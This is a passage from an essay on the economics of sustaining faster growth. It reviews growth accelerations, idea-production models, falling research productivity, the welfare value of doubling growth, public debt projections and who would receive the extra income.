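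They also listed 28 episodes since 1950 in which income per person grew by more than 6 percent a year. The median length was nine years, just above the eight-year minimum their method allowed, though seven were still under way when the data ended. Median growth after an episode was 2.1 percent, almost exactly the world average. Only two episodes were followed by even faster growth, in Korea in 1982 and in China in 1991.

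Growth in the best-known success stories lasted much longer than usual:

| Economy | Years of growth above 6 percent | Growth in those years, percent a year | Growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1959–1970 | 9.0 | 3.4 |
| Taiwan | 1962–1994 | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| Korea | 1962–1991 | 6.3, then 8.4 | 4.4 |
| China | 1977–2010 (end of data) | 7.6, then 8.6 | – |

These economies kept growth high for between 11 and 33 years, which transformed the lives of their people. By Hausmann and colleagues' figures, Korea, Taiwan and China more than doubled their growth rates. Japan was already growing by 5.8 percent a year before its boom, so its rate rose by only about 55 percent. But this was catch-up growth, as in postwar western Europe, and a frontier economy has no more advanced economy to catch up with. Japan, Taiwan and Korea later slowed to roughly half their earlier rate or less.

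### The nearest frontier case

The list of accelerations compiled by Hausmann and colleagues includes the United States, where growth supposedly more than doubled in 1961, from 0.9 to 3.9 percent a year. But the earlier figure covers years of repeated recessions, and the later one a long boom. American growth averaged 2.2 percent a year over the 1950s and 1960s together.

Pritchett and Summers use a stricter method. They choose the break years that best divide a country's whole record since 1950, then ignore small changes. They find no breaks for the United States. A first break generally requires a change of at least two percentage points, so they could have missed a smaller shift, but a lasting move from 2 to 4 percent should have shown up.

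The American productivity revival of about 1995 to 2004 is the closest thing to a recent acceleration at the frontier. Oliner and Sichel estimate that output per hour in American business outside farming grew by 1.36 percent a year from 1974 to 1990, 1.54 percent from 1991 to 1995 and 2.43 percent from 1996 to 2001. The last rate was almost 80 percent higher than the first.

ICT accounts for essentially all of the increase in labor productivity growth. Between the first period and the last, growth in output per hour rose by 1.07 percentage points and the ICT contribution rose by 1.11. More than half of the increased contribution came from firms buying computers and software faster, and the rest came from the industries that made them. Those industries produced only 2.5 percent of output in the late 1990s but added 0.77 points a year to national TFP growth, which required their own productivity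 to improve by about 30 percent a year. The boost was fragile because it depended on such rapid progress in so small a part of the economy.

The revival lasted about a decade, after which TFP growth fell by more than half, on Gordon's estimates. Because the revival started from an unusually low rate, it mostly returned growth to normal. Computers may have added a great deal to the *level* of American income, but even when their effect was greatest, they didn't raise productivity growth far above its postwar average.

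### The view over thousands of years

Over much longer periods, steady growth is unusual. Growth rates have risen many times over since prehistory, and several economists have built models in which this acceleration is normal.

Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) uses world population as a measure of technology because there are no good income figures for most of history. In Kremer's data, the world had about 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1, 900 million in 1800 and 3 billion in 1960. Population growth therefore averaged about 0.04 percent a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1, 0.09 percent from then to 1800, and 0.76 percent from 1800 to 1960.

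The explanation starts from the same pressure on land that Bouscasse and colleagues use. With a fixed amount of land, income per person is $y = A/L^{\alpha}$, where $A$ is technology and $L$ is population. Kremer assumes that whenever income rose above subsistence, population grew until it fell back again. Better technology then produced more people rather than richer people, and population growth was $1/\alpha$ times the growth of technology. Kremer also assumes that each person has the same chance of coming up with a new idea, and that everyone can use it, so that technology grows in proportion to the number of people. Putting the two together gives

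$$\frac{1}{L}\frac{dL}{dt} = k\,L,$$

where $k$ is a constant. Whenever population doubles, its growth rate doubles too. This has the same form as the equation for a "Type II" explosion with $\phi = 1$, so if nothing interferes, population becomes infinite on a definite date.

The simple model fits surprisingly well. Between 1800 and 1960 population grew by a factor of 3.4, and its growth rate rose by a factor of 3.5, from just under 0.6 percent a year in the early nineteenth century to 2 percent in the 1960s. Kremer also found support in geography. Rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania around the end of the last ice age. When Europeans renewed contact thousands of years later, the larger regions, which had started with more people, had more advanced technology. With so few regions, this evidence is suggestive at best.

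Other researchers have fitted the same history differently. Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) describes world output as a series of steady growth rates for hunting, farming and industry, each roughly a hundred times faster than the last. Growth could jump again, but two past jumps are very little evidence for predicting a third. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) returns to a smooth acceleration and adds random shocks. Fitted to world output since 10,000 BC, Roodman's model reaches infinity in 2047 in the median case. This suggests that the model leaves something out, and world growth since the 1970s has been slower than the model would predict.

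Growth rates are certainly far higher now than they were in 5000 BC, but the early data are too poor to settle whether they rose smoothly or in jumps. Published estimates of world population in the year 1 range from about 170 million to 400 million, and for 10,000 BC the highest is about ten times the lowest. Estimates of world output are even weaker, because for most of history they are a guess about population multiplied by a guess about income per person. The evidence is ambiguous even for England, which has some of the best records anywhere. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate zero productivity growth there before 1600, but the very slow growth that Kremer's data imply for 1200 to 1500 is also within their margin of error.

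Even if Kremer's account of the past is right, the pattern broke down in the second half of the twentieth century. Charles Jones's *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (2001) builds in the reason. In Jones's model, as in Kremer's, more people produce more ideas, and more ideas support more people. But parents choose how many children to have, and once incomes are high enough they choose fewer. (Jones also finds that the feedback between people and ideas is not enough by itself to explain the timing of modern growth. The simulations need a large increase in the share of income that inventors receive, through patents and other property rights.)

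World population growth peaked at about 2 percent a year in the 1960s. For today's population of more than 8 billion, Kremer's equation would predict growth above 5 percent a year, but actual growth is below 1 percent. Growth in world output has also slowed. The economist Angus Maddison estimated that it was almost 5 percent a year between 1950 and 1973 and about 3 percent a year over the next three decades. Extra output used to lead to a larger population, which produced more ideas, but in rich countries it now mostly raises income per person.

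## Why has more research not brought faster growth?

In Kremer's model, twice as many people have twice as many ideas, so technology improves twice as fast. Rich countries now pay far more people to look for ideas than they used to, but growth has not sped up. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017; final version 2020) estimates that American research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s. Over the same period, growth in total factor productivity (TFP) fell by almost half.

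### The idea production function

Economists describe the search for ideas with an "idea production function", which relates the number of new ideas per year to research effort and the stock of existing ideas:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\,R^{\lambda}\,A^{\phi}$$

$A$ is the stock of ideas, which economists usually measure by TFP, and $dA/dt$ is how much it grows in a year. $R$ is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and $\delta$ is a constant for how productive research is overall. The exponent $\lambda$ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. Twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas if $\lambda$ is 1, but only 41 percent more if it is one half, because many of them are working on the same ideas.

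The exponent $\phi$ is the effect of past discoveries on the next one. It is positive if old ideas make new ones easier to find, as better microscopes did for biologists, and negative if researchers have already picked off the easy ones. (With constant research effort and $\phi$ above 1, this becomes the equation for a "Type II" explosion, in which $\phi$ stood only for the part of the exponent above 1.)

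Ideas matter for growth because everyone can use the same one at once. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, points out that giving a million workers a computer each takes a million computers, but a spreadsheet program only has to be written once. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, $A$, and is proportional to it in the simplest version of the model.

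Dividing both sides of the equation by $A$ gives the growth rate:

$$g = \frac{\delta R^{\lambda}}{A^{1-\phi}}$$

For growth to be steady, the top and bottom of this fraction have to grow at the same rate. If research effort grows by $n$ percent a year, the top grows by $\lambda n$ percent, while the bottom grows by $(1-\phi)g$. Setting the two equal gives the steady-state growth rate,

$$g = \frac{\lambda n}{1-\phi},$$

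as long as $\phi$ is below 1.

Neither $\delta$ nor the number of researchers appears in this formula. The world could make all its researchers twice as productive, or hire twice as many, and the long-run growth rate would be the same, because it depends on how fast research effort *grows*. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. (The formula applies to the world, or at least to the frontier as a whole. As Jones notes, nobody thinks Luxembourg grows only because of ideas from researchers in Luxembourg.)

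Jones reads the aggregate American data as roughly consistent with $\lambda = 1$ and $\phi = -2$, which means that income per person grows in the long run at about one third the rate of research effort. Growth of 2 percent a year therefore requires research effort to grow by 6 percent a year, and growth of 4 percent requires 12 percent, which doubles research effort about every six years. No economy could hire people that fast for long. If 1 percent of workers do research and the workforce grows by 1 percent a year, increasing the number of researchers by 12 percent a year would make every worker a researcher after about 45 years.

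A one-time increase in research is much easier, but its effect on growth wears off. Suppose research effort has been growing by 6 percent a year, doubles overnight, and then resumes growing by 6 percent. Growth jumps from 2 percent to 4 percent. But the extra ideas make the next ones harder to find, so growth falls to 2.8 percent after ten years, 2.4 percent after twenty and 2.1 percent after forty. It gradually returns to 2 percent, leaving income permanently 26 percent higher than it would have been.

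If research effort doubles and then stays constant, growth starts at 4 percent but falls to about 0.6 percent within fifty years and keeps falling towards zero. This result also holds in newer models. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), research efficiency and the share of resources devoted to research affect the level of output, while sustained growth depends on population growth.

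Better researchers could in principle take the place of more researchers, but their quality would have to keep growing exponentially. If each year of schooling makes a researcher 5 percent more productive, and every researcher gets 20 years of it, each generation is more productive than unschooled workers by the same fixed amount. Schooling too, then, raises the level of income but not its long-run growth rate. In Lucas's 1988 model, education does produce permanent growth, but only if people whose parents had twice as much human capital (skills and knowledge) learn twice as much per hour. Jones finds essentially no evidence for this.

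### Measuring research productivity

Many growth models assume that a constant number of researchers can produce constant percentage growth. Bloom and colleagues test this by checking whether research productivity, which they define as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, is constant. They count researchers by dividing research spending by the average earnings of highly educated men, which gives the number of people the money could have hired.

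For the whole economy, the measure of research effort is national investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development but includes software, books and films. Research effort grew by 4.3 percent a year, while research productivity fell by more than 5 percent a year, to about one forty-first of its level in the 1930s. At that pace productivity halves every 13 years, so the United States would have to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep growing at the same rate.

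This figure is less informative than it looks. Since growth didn't rise, research productivity had to fall by at least as much as research effort grew, which accounts for a factor of 23 out of the 41. The calculation describes the puzzle clearly but can't explain it, so Bloom and colleagues also studied particular products, where it is easier to see what the research was for.

| What the research aimed to improve | Period | Change in research productivity, percent a year | $1-\phi$ |
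|---|---|---|---|
| TFP, whole economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3 | 3.4 |
| Density of computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8 | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −9.9 to −6.2 | 4.5 to 7.2 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −7.3 to −4.4 | 3.8 to 6.3 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −6.1 to −3.3 | 3.7 to 6.8 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4 to +1.3 | −0.9 to 2.5 |
| Number of new drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5 | – |
| Cancer mortality | 1975–2006 | −5.7 to −0.6 | – |
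| Breast cancer mortality | 1975–2006 | −10.1 to −6.1 | – |
| Heart disease mortality | 1968–2011 | −7.2 to −3.7 | – |

The ranges come from different ways of measuring research. For example, Bloom and colleagues counted either scientific publications or clinical trials for cancer and heart disease. Research productivity fell in almost every case, though not always steadily. In two of the cancer series it rose substantially from 1975 to the mid-1980s before falling.

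Computer chips are the most famous case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a regularity known as Moore's law, which works out at 35 percent growth a year. By 2014, keeping up that pace took about 18 times as much research as in 1971. (The factor is 8 on the narrowest count of the industry's research and 26 on the broadest.)

Chips also have one of the lowest values in the last column, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology improves. Each doubling of chip density cut research productivity by about 13 percent, whereas a doubling of TFP in the whole economy cuts it by about 90 percent. Research productivity in chips still fell fast because density doubled more than twenty times. Demand for better chips was strong enough to justify hiring more and more researchers, and the industry kept growing quickly despite the diminishing returns.

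Case studies may be unrepresentative, so Bloom and colleagues also looked at firms on the stock market, measuring the output of research by growth in sales and similar measures. Of the 469 firms whose sales they could follow for three decades, research productivity rose at 12 percent, stayed roughly constant at only about 4 percent, and fell at the rest. The blog Nintil notes that Böing and Hünermund later applied the same method outside the United States and also found that the same progress takes more research than it used to.

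The value of $\phi$ is much less certain than the direction of the trend. Dividing the fall in research productivity by TFP growth of about 1.5 percent a year gives 3.4 for $1-\phi$, while dividing the growth of research effort by TFP growth gives 2.9. Jones uses 3. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014) compares growth of 1.61 percent a year with research growth of 4.2 percent, a ratio of 0.38 instead of one third. At that ratio, 4 percent growth would require research effort to grow by about 10.5 percent a year instead of 12.

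These calculations assume that the economy was close to its steady state and that only research drove TFP. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) survey such methods in *Estimating Idea Production*. They call simply dividing one growth rate by another "naive" but recommend it for rough estimates. This method also can't separate $\lambda$ from $\phi$, because steady growth reveals only the ratio $\lambda/(1-\phi)$. However, the long-run growth rate depends on $\lambda$ and $\phi$ only through that ratio.

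### Where the 2 percent came from

If growth is one third of the growth of research effort, and research effort can grow only as fast as the population in the long run, population growth of 1 percent a year supports income growth of about 0.3 percent. American income per person has grown by 2 percent. Jones's growth accounting for the period since the 1950s attributes the difference to other sources:

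| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More human capital per person | 0.5 |
| A larger share of people working | 0.2 |
| TFP: more intensive research and better use of talent and resources | 1.0 |
| TFP: population growth | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 |

Capital doesn't appear because Jones counts it only when it grows faster than output. "More intensive research" means the share of people doing research has risen in the United States and the rest of the world.

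All the sources of growth except population growth have limits. People can't spend ever more years in school, and the share of people who work or do research can't rise above 100 percent. Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, calls these forces "inherently temporary". On this account, most of the apparently steady growth of the past 70 years came from these temporary forces, and the rate the American economy could sustain forever is closer to 0.3 percent than to 2 percent. If the population stopped growing, the sustainable rate would fall to zero.

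The transition could still last a long time. Many talented people in China and India have had no chance to become researchers, and various barriers have kept women out of inventing. Jones hopes for "new Einsteins" from these groups. They would raise the level of income but not its long-run growth rate, though the effect might support growth for decades. Machines that do research themselves could affect growth much more.

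An important weakness of Jones's accounting is that it assumes the semi-endogenous model is correct. The 0.3 is what that model implies about population, not an observation about growth. In some other models, the rising share of people in research would have had a permanent effect on growth.

### Spreading research over more products

In "fully endogenous" growth models, such as the one Paul Romer published in 1990, $\phi$ is exactly 1. The growth rate is then $\delta R^{\lambda}$, so a permanent increase in research permanently raises the growth rate. The simplest versions of these models fail Jones's 1995 test.

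In the late 1990s Pietro Peretto, Alwyn Young, Peter Howitt and others proposed a way around this problem. A bigger economy has more products, and researchers have to divide their attention among them. If there are $N$ products, and the quality of each improves in proportion to the number of researchers working on it, then

$$g = \alpha\,\frac{R}{N},$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. If the number of products grows in line with the population, a larger population brings more researchers and more products, and growth stays the same. But if the *share* of people doing research doubles, there are twice as many researchers per product, and growth doubles for good. Going from 2 to 4 percent would then take a single, large expansion of research instead of one that goes on forever.

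The evidence doesn't favour this idea. American research effort has grown by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, while the population has grown by a factor of about 2.6. If the number of products kept pace with the population, there are now about nine times as many researchers per product, and under this idea growth should be about nine times as fast.

Defenders could reply that the number of products has grown much faster than the population. Bloom and colleagues' case studies help test this reply. Corn remained a single crop between 1969 and 2009, but research on it increased and its research productivity fell. Computer chips are a less clear case because the category contains many products.

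Bloom and colleagues acknowledge one gap in their argument. All the extra research might have gone into improving existing products, while a constant number of researchers invented entirely new ones as productively as ever. They think this is unlikely, because no existing model explains why the number of these inventors would stay constant while the population grew.

Another objection to fully endogenous growth is theoretical: it requires $\phi$ to equal exactly 1. If $\phi$ is slightly below 1, growth from a constant research effort fades, and if it is slightly above 1, growth explodes. Semi-endogenous models also need an exact proportionality, because they assume that the number of people added each year is proportional to population. Jones replies that this assumption has a physical basis, because people, like bacteria, reproduce in proportion to their number, and that there is no comparable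 reason why ideas should.

### Growth by constant amounts

All these models try to explain growth at a constant percentage rate. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that TFP instead grows by constant *amounts*. Suppose TFP starts at 100 and gains 2 points every year. TFP growth is 2 percent at first, 1 percent after fifty years and 0.67 percent after a hundred. In Philippon's model, living standards keep rising by larger and larger amounts, but their growth rate still falls towards zero.

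Philippon used British data from 1600 to 1914 and American data from 1890 onwards. According to a summary in *Research Highlights*, published by his business school, NYU Stern, American total factor productivity has grown along a straight line for 90 years, and the additive model outperforms the exponential one in every country with data. Over longer periods, the line has become steeper three times: in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930.

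Callum Jones (not Charles Jones, of the growth accounting), López-Salido and Philippon extend this argument in *Is Growth Additive?* (2026). They use Bayesian methods, which start with a probability for each model and revise it using the data. Even when they start by treating the additive model as unlikely, the American data lead them to prefer it. Professional forecasts and international TFP figures also fit additive growth but not exponential growth.

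The three breaks weaken the case for additive growth. Over a long enough period, a line that gets steeper every century or two looks much like an exponential curve, and the additive model doesn't explain what causes the breaks. A commenter in the forum thread *Discussion on Thomas Philippon’s paper on TFP growth being linear* cites a reanalysis in which exponential growth fits the longer record better. In the reanalysis, the straight line's advantage in recent data comes mostly from how the models treat random errors.

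The choice of data matters too. If TFP was 100 in 1920, Gordon's growth rates imply that it rose by an average of 3.1 points a year until 1970 and 1.9 points a year from then until 2014. The annual gain in points therefore fell, though proportionally less than the percentage growth rate did.

Additive growth also explains very little of why more research has not brought faster growth. If TFP has risen by the same amount each year while research effort grew 23-fold, then the gain per unit of research effort has still fallen by a factor of 23, not much better than the factor of 41 when gains are measured in percentage growth. Charles Jones notes that with $\phi = -2$, even improvements of a fixed size get harder to achieve.

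It is hard to tell additive from semi-endogenous growth with only a few decades of data, because growth also slows for a long time in a semi-endogenous model if research effort grows more slowly than it used to. Neither model gives any reason to expect 4 percent growth, but their predictions would differ if research effort kept growing at a steady rate. Growth would then settle at a positive rate in the semi-endogenous model and keep slowing in the additive one.

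### Are ideas harder to find, or harder to turn into growth?

For the economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues measure ideas by the growth that follows from them, so they can't tell whether researchers are finding fewer ideas or each idea is adding less to growth. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) try to separate these by measuring ideas by patents instead. They matched American patents to Census Bureau records covering private employers from 1977 to 2021, then compared research with patents and patents with growth.

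Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. They fell among publicly traded firms, which earlier studies had relied on, but those firms account for a shrinking share of patents. A firm that increased its R&D by 10 percent got about 2.5 percent more patents in the late 1970s and nearly 5 percent more by the 2010s. To check whether patents had become worse, Fort and colleagues also counted citations by other firms and "breakthrough" patents, which differ from earlier patents but resemble later ones. Both rose relative to R&D.

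The link between patents and growth didn't weaken either. From 1977 to 1982, firms whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster had 1.2 points more growth in sales per worker. From 2012 to 2017, the difference was 3.7 points. These correlations don't prove that the patents caused the growth. But once Fort and colleagues account for patents, employment, and the size and age of firms, the growth left unexplained drops after the early 2000s. They conclude that something else has been holding growth back.

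Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) also question whether ideas are running out, and blame a shortage of research equipment instead. They estimate that researchers and their equipment are complements, so adding people without adding laboratories and computers achieves less and less. If they are right, more investment could raise research output, though the equipment would have to keep growing along with the number of researchers.

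Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas because firms keep many inventions secret, and the ideas that matter most for growth may never be patented. Fort and colleagues adjust R&D spending for consumer prices, while Bloom and colleagues adjust it for wages, but this difference can't explain their disagreement. Wages of skilled workers have risen faster than prices, so adjusting Fort and colleagues' spending for wages would make research effort grow more slowly and patents per unit of effort rise even faster.

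A bigger difference is that Fort and colleagues judge whether ideas are "harder to find" by counting new patents, while Bloom and colleagues ask how hard it is to achieve a given *percentage* improvement. In the idea production function, if $\phi$ is between 0 and 1, each researcher finds more new ideas as the stock grows, but percentage growth still gets harder. If patents are a good measure of ideas, the patent evidence is therefore hard to reconcile with $\phi = -2$, but it doesn't show that $\phi$ is 1. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that more patents per year need not mean faster growth in the stock of patents, although they find that the growth rate of the national stock did rise over the period.

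The two sets of findings fit together in Jones's more general version of the formula,

$$g = \frac{\sigma\lambda n}{1-\phi},$$

where $\sigma$ is the percentage increase in income that comes from 1 percent more ideas. The aggregate data suggest that the whole fraction is about one third of $n$. This could be because ideas are getting much harder to find, or because they are getting only slightly harder to find and each adds less to income. In both cases, growth of 4 percent would need research effort to grow by about 12 percent a year.

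Fort and colleagues' own figures don't show research producing faster growth either. R&D spending roughly tripled, but the sales growth they attribute to patents was 4 percentage points in both 1982–1987 and 1997–2002, and 2 points in 2012–2017.

Fort and colleagues' account would be more hopeful if the forces holding growth back could be reversed. For example, very large firms might be keeping competitors from using new ideas, and better competition policy could then raise growth for a while without more research. But they observe these forces only as a decline common to all firms, which has many possible causes. They suggest that one firm's ideas may now do less to raise other firms' productivity. Even if firms found and used their own ideas as well as ever, the economy would then get less growth from the same research, which is what Bloom and colleagues measured.

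## What would doubling growth be worth, and when is a change transformational?

By Jones's figures, sustaining 4 percent growth would require research effort to double about every six years. That would be enormously expensive, and the benefit would depend mostly on how long the faster growth lasted. At 2 percent a year, income doubles in 35 years, and at 4 percent in under 18. The table shows how an income that starts at 100 would grow.

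| Growth per year | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 50 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 122 | 149 | 269 | 724 |
| 2.5 percent | 128 | 164 | 344 | 1,181 |
| 4 percent | 148 | 219 | 711 | 5,050 |
| 4 percent for ten years, then 2 percent | 148 | 180 | 327 | 880 |

After 50 years, income is 7.1 times its starting level at 4 percent growth and 2.7 times at 2 percent. After a century, it is 50.5 times at 4 percent and 7.2 times at 2 percent.

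Very little of this benefit comes early. After ten years at 4 percent, people are 21 percent richer than they would have been at 2 percent, which is a lot, but no more than a good ten-year boom would give them. Less than 2 percent of the extra income from the first 50 years arrives in the first ten. A government that doubled the growth rate would be out of office long before most of the benefit arrived.

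If growth doubles to 4 percent for only ten years, income stays 21 percent higher than it would have been at 2 percent, but by year 50 people have missed 87 percent of the gain from a permanent doubling. A much smaller but permanent increase eventually raises income more than the temporary doubling does. Growth of 2.5 percent leaves income only 5 percent higher after ten years, but it overtakes the temporary doubling after about 40 years and leaves income 28 percent higher after 50.

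Generations may be easier to picture than growth rates. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, imagines people who become parents at 30 and compares their children's income with their own. At 2 percent growth, the children are 1.8 times as rich as their parents were at the same age, and at 4 percent they are 3.2 times as rich. At 7 percent they are about eight times as rich. (For 20 percent growth, Harford gives a figure of about 500 times, but this comes from rounding up to three doublings a decade. The exact figure is about 240, which is still hard to imagine.)

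### How much would people give up for faster growth?

Being seven times richer in 50 years is obviously good, but it is less obvious what it is worth today. Robert Lucas worked out a standard way to answer such questions in a 1987 book, and Lucas, in *Macroeconomic Priorities*, a 2003 lecture, explains the method. Take two paths for consumption, meaning what people buy and use, and ask by what percentage consumption on the worse path would have to rise, in every year, to make a person indifferent between the two. Lucas assumes that this person values a stream of consumption $c_t$ at

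$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\left(\frac{1}{1+\rho}\right)^{t}\frac{c_t^{\,1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The discount rate $\rho$ is how much less the person cares about wellbeing for each year it lies in the future. The parameter $\gamma$ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If $\gamma$ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and if $\gamma$ is 2, it is worth a quarter as much. When $\gamma$ is 1, a logarithm replaces the fraction. Lucas calls $\gamma$ the coefficient of risk aversion, because the same property makes people dislike gambles. He reports that economists use values from 1 to 4.

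Lucas's lecture is about booms and recessions. With $\gamma$ equal to 1, the person would pay only about one-twentieth of 1 percent of consumption to get rid of them altogether. Barlevy (2005) puts the figure from the 1987 book at no more than 0.1 percent. But the formula works equally well for growth. If $\gamma$ is 1 and $\lambda$ is the required increase in consumption, a permanent move from 2 to 4 percent is worth

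$$\ln(1+\lambda)=\frac{\ln 1.04-\ln 1.02}{\rho}.$$

At a discount rate of 5 percent, this comes to 47 percent more consumption in every year. Equivalently, people would be willing to give up 32 percent of their consumption forever, starting immediately, in return for the faster growth. They would be poorer than otherwise for the first 20 years and richer after that. Even a tenth of a percentage point of extra growth would be worth 2 percent of consumption, about 40 times as much as ending booms and recessions.

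These values are very sensitive to $\rho$ and $\gamma$. The table gives the value of permanently raising growth from 2 to 4 percent, as a percentage increase in consumption.

| Discount rate | $\gamma=1$ | $\gamma=2$ | $\gamma=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 47 | 27 | 14 |
| 2 percent | 164 | 48 | 19 |
| 1 percent | 597 | 64 | 21 |
| Approaching zero | no limit | 96 | 24 |

At a discount rate of 5 percent, wellbeing 50 years from now counts for only 9 percent of wellbeing today, and most of the benefit of faster growth comes even later. A lower discount rate makes growth far more valuable, but only if $\gamma$ is small. If $\gamma$ is 4, people already much richer than us gain almost nothing from more income, so the weight we give their wellbeing hardly matters. I doubt anyone could defend a single number from this table. The comparison with other policies is more reliable, because even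 the lowest value is many times the gain Lucas finds from ending a 10 percent inflation (1 percent of income) or abolishing taxes on capital income (2 to 4 percent of consumption).

The discount rate also determines how much a temporary boost is worth relative to a permanent one. With $\gamma$ at 1 and a discount rate of 5 percent, ten years of 4 percent growth are worth 16 percent of consumption, about a third of the value of a permanent doubling. At a discount rate of 1 percent, they are worth 20 percent of consumption, while a permanent doubling is worth 597 percent.

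The calculation assumes that people wouldn't have to give up any consumption to get faster growth, but they would. Lucas's tax example gives some idea of how much this matters. Without taxes on capital income, consumption would eventually be 7.5 to 15 percent higher, but people would first have to consume less while they built up the extra capital, which would cancel most of the gain. A country that doubled growth by moving ever more workers into research would have to keep making a similar sacrifice indefinitely.

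### What faster growth would do to public debt

Growth also makes public debt easier to carry, because tax revenue rises with income and old debts shrink relative to the economy. *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office's (CBO) main forecast, projects that total GDP will grow by an average of 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036. Federal debt held by the public would rise from 101 to 120 percent of GDP by 2036. CBO expects it to reach 175 percent by 2056, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO's Long-Term Outlook*. CBO notes that these projections already include some faster productivity growth from generative AI.

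CBO also periodically estimates what would happen if total factor productivity (TFP) grew half a percentage point faster or slower than it expects. The main projection in CBO's *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios* (2025) has TFP growing by 1 percent a year and debt rising from 100 percent of GDP to 156 percent in 2055. Fox writes in *One way to ease the U.S. debt crisis?* that the debt ratio could level off instead if TFP grew by 1.5 percent a year.

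That is probably too hopeful now, because CBO finished those forecasts before Congress passed the 2025 budget law, which made the outlook markedly worse. The current projection looks more like the one from 2023, when CBO expected debt of 181 percent of GDP after 30 years. Half a point of extra productivity growth lowered that to 137 percent, still well above the starting level of 98 percent, while half a point less raised it to 228 percent. *CBO's Long-Term Outlook Underscores the Need for Immediate Fiscal Reform*, from the National Taxpayers Union, an advocacy group, puts the gain over the coming decade at 7 percent of GDP in extra output and 12 percent of GDP in lower debt, but gives no source for either number. Taking 12 points off CBO's 120 percent would leave debt slightly higher than it is today.

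The debt figures understate what half a point of growth is worth to households. American Action Forum's *Highlights of CBO's Long-Term Alternative Scenarios Report* reports that, in the 2024 edition, income per person in 2054 is 20,800 dollars higher with faster productivity growth and 17,400 dollars lower with slower growth.

How much growth would stop the debt ratio from rising altogether? Estimates published in the autumn of 2026 range from 3 to 6 percent a year:

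| Who | Growth of real GDP needed, percent a year |
|---|---|
| Scott Bessent, Treasury Secretary | 3 |
| Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget | 3.3 |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 3.5–4 |
| Phillip Swagel, director of CBO | 5–6 |

The second figure comes from the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Don't Count on Growth to Fix the Debt* (2026) and the others from Ma (2026), in *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*. Swagel warned that his figure was a back-of-the-envelope number, and it is fairly easy to reconstruct. When debt equals one year's GDP, the ratio of debt to GDP holds steady if GDP, including inflation, grows by about as much as the deficit adds to the debt. The Committee expects deficits to reach 6.9 percent of GDP, so the economy would have to grow by about 7 percent including inflation, or 5 percent without it. The lower estimates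 presumably include the extra tax revenue from faster growth, which would shrink the deficit.

Adding two percentage points to CBO's projection would give growth of 3.8 percent. That is enough to stabilise the debt on the Committee's estimate, and about enough on Penn Wharton's, but it falls well short on Swagel's. It wouldn't balance the budget on anyone's figures, and the Committee thinks that would take 7.2 percent.

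Growth is likely to help less than simple arithmetic suggests, for several reasons. Swagel points out that a strong economy tends to raise interest rates, and that higher wages lead to higher Social Security benefits. Fox cites economists at Deutsche Bank who warn that politicians may spend the windfall. Bove (2026), in *AI could wipe $2.2 trillion off the national debt*, says longer lives could reduce the savings from AI, because people would draw pensions and medical benefits for more years. The Committee adds that the required growth would be significantly higher if most of the extra income went to owners of capital, because the United States taxes capital more lightly than wages.

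### Who gets the extra income?

That last possibility matters beyond the budget. Income per person is an average, and it can double without most people getting any richer. Suppose growth rises to 4 percent, so that output doubles in 18 years, but the share of income that goes to workers falls from two thirds to one third. Total wages would then be the same as at the start. Workers would have done better with 2 percent growth and an unchanged share, which would have raised total wages by about 42 percent.

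For most of the industrial era this was a remote worry, because labour's share of income was roughly constant. It is less remote if the faster growth comes from machines that can replace workers. In the models that Trammell and Korinek review, machines that can do nearly all the work greatly raise growth and push labour's share towards zero, but wages can rise or fall. If people still do some things better than machines, an abundance of machines makes those skills more valuable and wages rise quickly. But if robots become such a good investment that capital moves out of the tools and equipment workers use, wages can fall while output grows rapidly.

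Lucas's method leaves all of this out because it treats the country as one representative consumer. Córdoba and Verdier (2005) extend it to a population in which some people consume much more than others. They find that growing at the American rate of 2.1 percent a year, rather than not at all, is worth a permanent 26 percent of consumption, while inequality within the country reduces welfare by the equivalent of 45 percent of consumption. A benevolent planner would accept an economy that shrank by 1 percent a year if that eliminated this inequality.

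I wouldn't take this trade literally. A century of shrinking by 1 percent a year would leave everyone equally poor, and the trade looks attractive only because the planner discounts the future. There is also no reason to think that giving up growth would end inequality. But the comparison does show an awkward feature of the method. When $\gamma$ is large, an extra dollar is worth much more to the poor than to the rich. This makes inequality more harmful, so it matters more who gets the growth. It also makes doubling average growth less valuable, because future people will be richer than us anyway.

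### Where people draw the line

Proposed thresholds for calling an increase in growth transformational differ very widely. The table converts each one into growth of income per person, assuming growth starts at 2 percent a year.

| Threshold | Growth, percent a year | Years to double | Income after ten years, from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 | 35 | 122 |
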